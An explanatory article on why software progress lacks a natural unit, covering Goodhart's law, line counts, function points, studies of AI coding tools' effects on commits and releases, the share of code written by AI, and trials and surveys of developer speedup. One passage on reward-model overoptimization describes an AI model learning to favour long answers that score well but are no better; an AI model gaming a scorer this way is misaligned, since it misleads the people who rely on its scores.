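# Measuring progress in software, and what the measurement problems do to forecasts of AI

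## Why software progress has no natural unit

Software progress is improvement in computer programs and in the methods people use to make them. Economists, engineering managers and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) want to know how fast it happens, but nobody has found a quantity of software that they can simply count to measure it. They instead track stand-ins, such as the number of lines in a program, an AI system's score on a test, or the price of using the system. Forecasts of AI rely on these stand-ins, so errors in the stand-ins carry over into the forecasts.

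Progress in computer hardware is easier to measure. An engineer can count the transistors on a chip, time how many arithmetic operations it performs in a second, and divide by the price. Transistors do much the same job as one another, so doubling the count doubles a definite quantity. These measures are also proxies, since buyers want work done, not transistors. They can also grow at different rates, as operations per dollar and operations per joule may do. But each measure has a unit, and two engineers who measure separately will agree.

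*No Silver Bullet* (1986), by the computer scientist Fred Brooks, gives the classic account of why software has no natural unit. Brooks argued that no two parts of a program are alike above the level of the single statement. When two parts are alike, the programmer merges them into a subroutine, a named block of code that other parts of the program can call. Good practice therefore removes the repetition that would make counting meaningful. Suppose a program contains the same 40-line routine in three places, 120 lines in all. A programmer replaces the copies with one routine and three one-line calls, 43 lines in all. The program does the same thing as before and is easier to repair, but its line count has fallen by almost two thirds.

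Brooks also held that specifying, designing and testing the idea behind a piece of software is harder than writing the code. Counting code therefore misses most of that work. It also misses how much the software is used. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so ten million people can run the same code as ten, and a routine that runs once a year may be identical to one that runs a billion times a day.

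Brooks also made a forecast in *No Silver Bullet*. He wrote that no single development in technology or management promised by itself a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade, and that programmers should never expect the twofold gains every two years that hardware makers achieved under Moore's law. The forecast is hard to test, partly because Brooks had to describe software progress in multiples, as hardware makers did, and it is unclear what a program ten times as simple would look like.

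"Software progress" also has two meanings. It can mean what programmers produce, such as applications, features and repairs. It can also mean AI software progress, which is the improvement in AI systems that comes from better algorithms and data rather than more computing power. A programmer who finishes a booking website in half the usual time adds to what programmers produce but not to AI software progress. A researcher who changes one line in a training program may contribute to AI software progress while adding nothing to what programmers produce.

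Researchers can measure AI software progress indirectly through training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the operations, they can call it a twofold gain. But performance has no natural unit either, so judging whether it is the same requires another measure, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results.

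### Proxies and their scales

A proxy is a quantity that people count in place of something they cannot count directly. Schools, for example, use exam grades as a proxy for learning. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the thing it is named after. A maths test made of long stories has low construct validity if the pupils can barely read the language, because their marks depend mostly on reading.

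Even a valid measure may support only some kinds of statement, depending on its scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order. Finishing places in a race show that the first runner beat the second, but not whether the gap was a tenth of a second or ten minutes. An interval scale also has equal steps, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. Its zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as distance, has equal steps and a true zero, so ten kilometres is twice as far as five.

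Any transformation of the numbers that keeps their order preserves ordinal information. Only transformations of the form x → ax + b, with a positive, preserve interval information, and only those of the form x → ax preserve ratio information. For example, converting 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit gives 50, 68 and 86. The two steps are still equal, at 18 degrees each, but the ratio of the second reading to the first falls from 2 to 1.36.

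A maths test score is at best an ordinal measure of ability, meaning that it can rank pupils but can't measure how much better one is than another. Suppose one pupil scores 6 out of 10 and another scores 4. The first gave 50% more correct answers but is not necessarily 50% better at maths. The two extra correct answers might have been to the easiest questions or the hardest, and a different test might have produced scores of 9 and 8.

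An ordinal measure, which only ranks systems, cannot show whether progress is speeding up. Suppose the best system each year scores 1, 2, 3 and then 4 on such a measure. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which puts the systems in the same order. Progress looks steady on the original scores but accelerating on the squared ones, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer either set.

Doubling times ask even more of a measure. A quantity that starts at Q₀ and grows at a continuous rate g has the size Q(t) = Q₀e^(gt) after t years. It has doubled when e^(gT) = 2, so the doubling time is

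T = ln 2 / g.

With g = 0.35 a year, T is 0.693 / 0.35, or about two years. The continuous rate g is a little lower than the annual percentage people normally quote, so g = 0.35 corresponds to growth of about 42% a year. The formula also lets us compare Brooks's two yardsticks. Doubling every two years gives a factor of 32 in a decade, while a tenfold gain in a decade means doubling about every three years.

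"Twice as much" is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. The series 10, 20, 40 doubles at every step, but on an interval scale the zero is arbitrary, so we can add 100 to each number and get 110, 120, 140, which does not double at any step. Hours, dollars and arithmetic operations have a true zero. So does a time horizon (the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human), although a doubling in hours need not be a doubling in ability.

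### Goodhart's law

Some proxies work well until people start to rely on them. *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) describes an example from the economist Charles Goodhart's time at the Bank of England. Around 1970 he estimated how the public's demand for money depended on incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable for both a narrow definition of money (M1) and a broad one (£M3) that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred the broad measure for judging monetary conditions, and it used his work as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. The equation for broad money had failed within a couple of years of being estimated, though the one for narrow money kept working.

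Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart attributes much of the problem to the new rules, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. Eventually, some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing money they had borrowed. He was struck that similar equations broke down in most developed countries in those years, and that the failure was almost always worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia.

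Goodhart wrote in the footnote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Goodhart was writing about a relationship between two economic quantities that a government tries to use for control. Strathern's version covers any measure that becomes a target, and it omits his cautious "tend to".

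*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the collapse. In its set-up, a regulator (anyone who uses numbers to make choices) cares about a goal G but sees only a metric M, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold on M.

**Regressional.** A team writes fifty versions of a program, times each of them once and keeps the fastest. The winner is probably a good version, and probably also had a lucky run. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as M = G + noise: selecting for a high M selects for both terms. If goal and noise are independent, follow normal distributions with mean zero, and have variances σ²_G and σ²_N, the best estimate of the goal is

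E[G | M] = M × σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_N).

If true speed and measurement error have equal variances, the best estimate for a version that measured 10% faster than average is that it is only 5% faster. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of rational agents, describes it as seemingly the easiest of the four variants of Goodhart's law to beat, by using Bayes' rule to discount the score. The two positions are compatible because discounting corrects the estimate but does not show which of the fifty versions was really the fastest.

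**Extremal** failures occur when selection pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. The newsletter essay *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* gives the example of function size. Programmers use the small size of functions (self-contained blocks of code) as a proxy for legibility, and splitting a 300-line function usually does help the reader. But if programmers keep splitting until every function has two lines, the reader has to follow the logic through hundreds of fragments, even though nobody has cheated. Manheim and Garrabrant trace such failures either to a simplified rule that was accurate only over the observed range, or to a real change in how the system behaves beyond that range, as when the wind exceeds what a wind gauge can register. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because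 the change can be abrupt.

In the **causal** kind of failure, a metric is correlated with a goal but does not produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models trained against an automatic scorer, gives a hypothetical example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the scorer learns to favour length, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant define the causal kind more narrowly, as requiring an intervention. Under their definition, choosing among existing answers leads only to regressional or extremal failures. A rule that every answer must have at least 500 words would count as causal, because it changes length directly without changing informativeness.

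In the adversarial case, other people know the metric and have their own goals. A seller of compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) might tune its product to the one speed test that buyers consult. Or the regulator may pay for the metric itself and get what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly legendary episode in colonial India, where the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The software essay gives a milder example, in which programmers who are judged by the number of open reports in the bug tracker will close reports without fixing anything.

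*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage from optimising a measure depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large gaps occur. The paper separates a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. In the timing example, the gaps are small and the distributions are assumed to be normal, so harder selection still yields some real speed. But a program that merely stores the answers to the test questions can create a very large gap, because it can score far above every program that computes its answers and still be worthless.

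A common defence is to use several metrics at once, so that gaming one shows up in another. The 2023 edition of the DORA report, a regular study of how software teams deliver their work, recommends a combination of metrics. The software essay describes, from experience, how this can end in deadlock, with a team unable to improve X because it would hurt Y, or Y because it would hurt X. A weighted sum such as 0.7X + 0.3Y settles the dispute, but it is another metric that people can game. The essay ends up recommending engineering judgement, with the caveat that this advice does not scale.

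### Three ways for a proxy to fail

People now apply Goodhart's name so widely that its meaning has perhaps become ambiguous, as Manheim and Garrabrant remark. It helps to use the name for only one of three kinds of failure.

A proxy can measure the wrong thing from the start. Lines of code are a poor measure of what programmers achieve, even in a company where nobody looks at the count. Pressure to raise the count didn't cause this problem, so only a different measure can fix it.

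A proxy can rank systems correctly without measuring how far apart they are. Suppose one AI model solves 60% of a benchmark and another solves 40%, and every other test agrees that the first is better. The order is then fairly certain, but calling the first model "50% better" is still meaningless. Adding more questions of the same sort would make the ranking more reliable but wouldn't supply a unit. To establish a unit, someone has to show that equal increases in score correspond to equal increases in something else, such as hours saved.

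Finally, a sound proxy can track its goal less well once people are selected or rewarded for raising it. Only this problem is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that achievement tests may be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching, but lose that value when the scores become the aim of the teaching. The change is easier to detect with a second measure that nobody rewards, as when narrow money in Britain kept its old relationship while broad money lost it. AI developers do something similar when they choose between models on one set of data and estimate performance on another that they have held back.

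The errors also differ in direction. When a proxy decays, it normally rises faster than the goal, so recent progress looks larger than it was. A scale that ranks results without measuring the gaps between them can make steady progress look like either a boom or a stall, and collecting more scores on the same scale won't reveal which error has occurred.

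## Counting code, commits and the share written by AI

Lines of code became the routine measure of programming in the late 1960s. According to *History of software metrics as a subject area*, people measured productivity in lines per programmer per month and quality in defects per thousand lines. Both ratios treat the number of lines as the size of the program.

Different developers write the same program in the same language at very different lengths, as the blog post *Average lines added/deleted by commits across languages* (2024) points out. Lengths vary even more between languages. Suppose one team writes a program in 10,000 lines of a low-level language and takes 10 months. A second team writes the same program in 2,500 lines of a higher-level language, in which each line does more, and takes 6 months. The first team produced 1,000 lines a month and the second 417, so the team that finished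 four months earlier looks less than half as productive.

This paradox is a long-standing theme of the software consultant Capers Jones, author of *The Mess of Software Metrics* (2014). It arises because much of the work in a project, such as deciding what the program should do, takes the same time however many lines there are. Call that fixed time F, and suppose that both teams write code at the same rate of r lines a month. Then

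10 = F + 10,000/r and 6 = F + 2,500/r,

which gives r = 1,875 and F = 4⅔ months. The two teams write code equally fast, but the second spreads its fixed 4⅔ months over a quarter as many lines. The textbook page *Cross-language productivity comparisons* has a similar case, in which a programmer using a low-level language produces 714 lines a month and one using the language C produces 300, although the C version costs less and arrives sooner.

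Defects per thousand lines can mislead in the same way. If the long program has 20 defects and the short one has only 10, the short one still has twice the defect rate.

In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the best-known objection to counting lines. He called lines per month a costly unit because it encourages "insipid code", and argued that anyone who counts lines should regard them as "lines spent" rather than "lines produced". His wider complaint was that managers treated programs like any other device that workers turn out in countable amounts. Dijkstra gave no data on what happens when companies count lines, but his argument for treating them as spent seems right, since somebody has to read, test and repair every line. A shorter program isn't always better, though, because a program that does more usually needs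 more code.

The other famous objection is an anecdote about the team behind Apple's Lisa computer. According to the Computer History Museum's *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code*, the team's managers began in 1982 to require programmers to report on a weekly form how many lines of code they had written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of QuickDraw, the graphics software, making it six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter, so he entered −2000. A few weeks later the managers stopped asking him to fill in the form. Accounts differ on the details. The teaching notes *Defining Productivity* describe a timesheet and a daily count, and say Atkinson replaced 2,000 lines with something shorter, which would make the net reduction less than 2,000. The anecdote doesn't show how often programmers had weeks like this, or whether the form changed how anyone else at Apple worked.

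Function points were the main attempt to fix this problem. Allan Albrecht of IBM presented them in 1979 as a way to count what a program does for its users instead of the code inside it. An analyst lists the program's inputs, outputs, enquiries and internal files and gives each a weight, typically 4 for an input, 5 for an output, 4 for an enquiry and 10 for a file. A booking system with 10 inputs, 6 outputs, 5 enquiries and 3 files comes to 40 + 30 + 20 + 30 = 120 function points. If the two teams above had both written this system, the first would have produced 12 function points a month and the second 20, which ranks them correctly.

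Function points therefore remove the paradox, but they aren't a natural unit, because their weights are conventions. Nobody can check whether a file is worth two and a half inputs. Atkinson's rewrite would also have earned few or no points, because it made an existing function faster without adding a new one. *Understanding Software Productivity*, a survey of earlier studies, found that, depending on the indicator, modest changes in technology could appear to raise productivity by 300% in five years, and major changes could appear to do very little.

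### From code to software in use

Developers now keep their code in systems that also record commits, pull requests and releases, all of which can be counted. A commit is a set of related changes that a developer saves together. A pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and merge them into the main version of the program. A release is a packaged version for users. If AI tools speed up coding, these counts can show how much of the gain reaches the later stages.

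In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) made this comparison for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit code while the developer supervises; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and return finished changes. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Matching with developers from the same year would have been less reliable, because some would have been using AI without leaving any public trace.

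The table gives the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last row adds up the three rows above it.

| Tool | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228.2% | +35.9% | +11.0% | +13.6% | +10.2% |
| Interactive agents | +741.3% | +109.1% | +65.5% | +25.5% | +20.3% |
| Autonomous agents | +658.3% | +33.6% | +71.8% | +13.8% | not measured |
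| Sum | +1,627.8% | +178.6% | +148.3% | +52.9% | +30.5% |

Press accounts of the study differ because they quote different sets of figures from the same version of the paper, dated 27 May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases from the latest AI coding tools. These figures are for interactive agents alone. MIT Sloan reported up to 180% more coding activity, 50% more projects and 30% more releases, which are the rounded sums for all three kinds of tool. The trade publication LeadDev mixed the two sets and seems to attribute the 741% to autonomous agents, whose figure is 658%.

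The sums don't describe any actual group of developers, because the autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022 and the agent figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025. The gains from agents also varied widely between products. Adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made 29% more releases, but the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether this variation comes from the tools or from the people who chose them.

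All these figures are also averages of each developer's own percentage change, so someone who rarely writes code counts as much as someone who writes it all day. Demirer and colleagues give the example of one developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their total rises only from 101 to 112, or 11%. (The paper gives 5%, because it divides the average gain of 5.5 commits by the pair's total instead of their mean.) In the real data, interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier activity gives a rise of about 70% in total commits, well below the 109% average.

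People may also adopt a tool just when they are about to do more work. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two products without AI. Commits rose by 23% in the long run after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, but they found no lasting effect from GitHub Pro, a paid subscription. Even if the whole Docker effect comes from timing, most of the gain in commits from interactive agents remains.

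Why do the gains shrink on the way to a release? Demirer and colleagues put it down to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is how strongly a stage depends on what the previous stage delivers, and σ is how easily more of that material can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once gives a factor of 1.54 for files, compared with a measured 1.51. Applying it repeatedly gives 1.30 for commits and 1.09 for releases, compared with measured factors of 1.36 and 1.10.

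With σ below 1, G at the next stage cannot exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, however large A becomes. The gain is smaller by the time it reaches releases, so in this model a tool that only wrote code could raise releases by at most about 9%, even if it wrote an unlimited amount. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which fits the researchers' view that agents also help with some of the later work.

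Part of the shrinkage may not come from bottlenecks. Coding agents tend to write longer code for the same job, which would inflate the number of lines. Demirer and colleagues accept that this could affect lines and files, but reply that wordy code doesn't add commits, pull requests or releases, and that the gains also shrink for autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. This is a good answer for the later stages, but the model starts from the number of lines, so any padding makes the first bottleneck look tighter than it is.

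Releases vary in size too. A team that publishes a new version every month could put twice as many improvements in each without changing its number of releases. The release figures also cover only the minority of developers who had made a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool. A 20% rise in releases could therefore mean a larger or smaller rise in the amount of useful software developers delivered.

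Demirer and colleagues used app store data to measure use more directly. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and the number of new Android apps recovered after years of decline. But total use of new apps and extensions didn't rise. The researchers added up the ratings (for iPhone) or downloads (for Android and Chrome) that each month's new releases received in their first three months. From 2024 to 2025, these totals stayed roughly level for iPhone and Android and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

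The additional apps might be poor, or people might not have found them yet, and the data can't separate the two. App stores also leave out the software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. The developer figures are for the tools of 2025. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November of that year, so the figures for current tools could be quite different.

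### When the count is also the target

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

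The company reached its target in the tenth month, but the size of the gain depends on how pull requests are counted. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers in months when they produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31. Neither figure separates the effect of AI from other changes at the company.

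To isolate that effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI with the output of coworkers in the same month whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplies output by 1.46. They are more confident that AI increases output than they are about the size of the increase. Their simplest model gives an average increase of 42% from adoption, while two methods designed for staggered adoption give 14% and 18%, and the 18% is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They argue that those two methods understate an effect that grows with use.

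Goodhart's law would apply here because a public target gives developers a reason to raise their count of pull requests without doing more work. The researchers looked for signs of this in four ways. Counts rose by only about 10% soon after the announcement, when pressure alone should have raised everyone's. The larger gains came after each developer adopted AI, and reached a factor of two after about nine months. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, when it should have become shorter if developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes both grew faster than the total, so the additional pull requests were not mainly routine upkeep. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

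The evidence on timing seems the strongest of the four. The evidence on length is weaker because it relies on counting lines. If AI writes longer code for the same job, a developer could split the work into more pieces and still submit longer ones. Sorting pull requests into features and fixes depends on their titles, which AI often writes. He and colleagues regard the checks as evidence against gaming, but write that the checks "do not show the value of the added code."

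The review behind each merged pull request changed most. The company's volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% in early 2025 to 68% in April 2026, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company's count of merged pull requests therefore measured something different by the end, because a larger share of them had been merged without human review.

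This could have happened without anyone cheating. A company overwhelmed by AI-written code might have relaxed its reviews even without a target, and we can't tell from the study how much the target contributed. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure would miss faults that take months to appear, or code that works but is hard to maintain.

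The same records show why the amount of AI that developers use is an even poorer measure of output. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that a model reads or writes. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code tokens rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Dijkstra's complaint about lines of code applies literally to tokens. A company that ranked its developers by tokens used would be ranking them by cost, and would reward anyone who set an agent a pointless task.

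### The share of code written by AI

AI companies often report what share of their code AI writes. Google says AI writes 75% of its new code. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude produced more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and has reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer. These figures are the companies' own, and the two percentages may have different denominators, since merged code excludes code that engineers wrote and then discarded.

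A share cannot show how much more a company produces. Let R be the amount of code per engineer now, as a multiple of the amount before AI, and let s be the share that AI writes. The amount that people still write themselves, compared with before, is then

H = R × (1 − s).

If AI writes 80% of the code (s = 80%) and total output is unchanged (R = 1), engineers write a fifth as much code themselves as they used to. If total output has instead grown fivefold (R = 5), engineers write as much as before and AI adds four times that amount.

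The company that He and colleagues studied is much closer to the first case. By April 2026 it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and output per developer had risen 2.09-fold. That makes H about 0.21, so developers were producing only about a fifth as many pull requests without AI as before. AI had replaced most of the work they used to do themselves. Someone who saw only the 90% figure and assumed that human output had stayed the same would have inferred a tenfold rise in total output.

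The same formula applies to Anthropic's two figures if they cover the same code and period. An eightfold rise with an AI share of exactly 80% gives H = 1.6, so engineers would be writing 60% more code by hand than before. Handwritten code would not have grown if the AI share were at least 87.5%, which is consistent with "more than 80%". The eightfold rise is in lines of code or something like them, so it is weak evidence of how much more the software does.

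It is also hard to say which code AI wrote. A developer may dictate a function in detail and have the model type it, or ask for a feature in one sentence and then rewrite half the result. Companies have to choose a rule for counting such code, and the measured AI share depends on that rule. He and colleagues relied on a label that the company attached to pull requests, but they could not observe how the company assigned it.

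Outside researchers count AI-written commits by looking for the marks that AI tools leave in public code records, so they miss any commit where the developer used AI and the tool left no mark. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, found marks from 29 tools on GitHub and confirmed AI-authored commits in 6,699 projects. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code had signed or written more than 5% of all public commits on GitHub by early 2026, which they call almost certainly an undercount. This figure is compatible with the companies' 75% or 80%, because it covers one tool, counts commits instead of code, and includes developers all over the world.

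Some people defend these counts, within limits. The blog post *Lines of code are useful* disputes the common claim that the measure is meaningless, and its first argument is that line counts can measure complexity. They can serve that purpose even if more lines aren't better. For example, a manager can reasonably start with the length of a codebase to estimate roughly how much code a new employee will have to learn.

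The AI share can be defended similarly, as a measure of how people work. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests written by AI rose from almost zero to about 90% in little more than a year. Whatever the value of the code, the developers' job had changed from writing most of it to directing and checking it, which matters to anyone planning training or review. Greg Wilson, in *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding*, dismisses 90% adoption of AI tools as "a procurement outcome, not a productivity outcome." His criticism is fair when the figure counts people who have opened the tool. A share of merged code is somewhat better evidence, because someone at the company, or an automated check, had to accept the code.

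The share of code written by AI becomes less informative as it rises. It can't pass 100%, so a company at 90% can gain at most 10 more percentage points, even if its tools improve as much in the next year as in the last. A forecaster who plotted only the share would see a steep climb and then a plateau, whether or not AI had stopped improving.

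## Measuring how much AI speeds up programmers and researchers

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or an organisation's work. An uplift of 2 means that a programmer does twice as much in a day, or finishes the same work in half the time. Comparing the time for the same task with and without AI avoids the need for a unit for measuring software. But once someone has done a task with AI, researchers can only estimate how long it would have taken that person without it.

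Researchers can ask people how much AI speeds them up, or run a trial that randomly decides when they may use AI. AI companies also rate how much of the work AI did, which is easier to record but doesn't measure speed.

Studies often give the change in time instead of the uplift. If AI cuts the time for a task by a fraction c, the uplift is 1/(1 − c). A task that takes 20% less time has an uplift of 1.25, and one that takes 19% more time has an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84.

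### Timing developers in a randomised trial

The best-known trial comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they might have used AI mainly on tasks that suited it, and the comparison would have mixed the effect of AI with the differences between tasks.

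When they could use AI, the developers mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

Earlier trials were usually simpler. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports one in which programmers had to write a web server as quickly as possible, some of them with GitHub Copilot. Giving everyone the same task makes their times easy to compare, but writing a small program from scratch is unlike most work in a large project, where developers have to fit each change into existing code. METR's trial used real work that the developers had chosen themselves.

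The slowdown was measured in 16 developers who knew their code unusually well and used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current tools. Developers may still misjudge their own speed with newer tools, though. Just after doing the work, those in the study believed on average that AI had sped them up, an error of about 40 percentage points.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The table shows the results METR (2026) published in February and the uplift each implies.

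| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 of the original group, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so either group might have gained nothing. METR still thinks that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, and that the new estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

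A trial can understate the uplift from AI if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI. All ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, an uplift of 1.9. If the developer withholds the long task from the trial, the measured uplift is 1, or no speedup.

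METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

METR is now redesigning the study, but each option has a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules, but they would cover less of a developer's normal work. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from withholding the ones that suit AI, but would make the trial less realistic than the original. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would remove most of the reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part. METR also plans to use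 surveys and records of ordinary work.

The bias is likely to grow as AI improves, because developers will lose more by working without it. A series of such trials could therefore show little change in uplift while true uplift was rising quickly.

### Asking people how much AI helps them

Surveys can estimate the speedup without requiring anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. METR asked how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer for speed was a factor of 3. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2.

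The questions about value probably come closer to what people want to know. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of two days, but the display might add little to the project.

Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR has several reasons to doubt the size of these answers. Two questions that should have produced roughly equivalent answers did not. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group, although their work may also differ from that of other respondents. METR looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of 10 or more. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

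Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusually interested in AI. METR raised similar doubts about calibration in its 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey. If people exaggerate the speedup by a constant factor, a survey repeated every year could still show the trend. But people may exaggerate more as AI becomes more impressive, or less as they grow used to it.

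A cheaper approach is to have an AI model estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions that seven of its staff ran in January 2026. It estimated the time the staff actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. A model then estimated from a summary of each session how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand.

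Dividing the second time by the first gave factors of about 1.5 to 13 for the seven people. METR treats these as rough upper limits on each person's true uplift. The model's times were usually longer than people's in the 34 cases METR could compare. The records also left out everything the staff did without Claude Code, including meetings.

### From faster tasks to faster work

Speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole job by less. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the effect. If a part takes a share p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

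U = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

Suppose coding takes 40% of a programmer's working time and becomes five times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, and coding now takes 0.4/5, or 8%, of the original total. The whole job becomes 1/(0.6 + 0.08) = 1.47 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the whole job would be only 1/0.6, or 1.67, times faster.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic said that human review became the constraint in its own work as Claude wrote more code. The company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

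The share p has to be measured from how people spent their time before they used AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI and four hours in meetings, and whose coding is four times faster with AI. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the whole job 20, so the researcher is 2.5 times faster overall. Amdahl's law gives 2.5 if p is 80%, coding's share of the 20 hours without AI, but only 1.6 if p is 50%, its share of the eight hours with AI. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham 2026) treats the choice between the two shares as a standard economic problem about how people respond when prices change.

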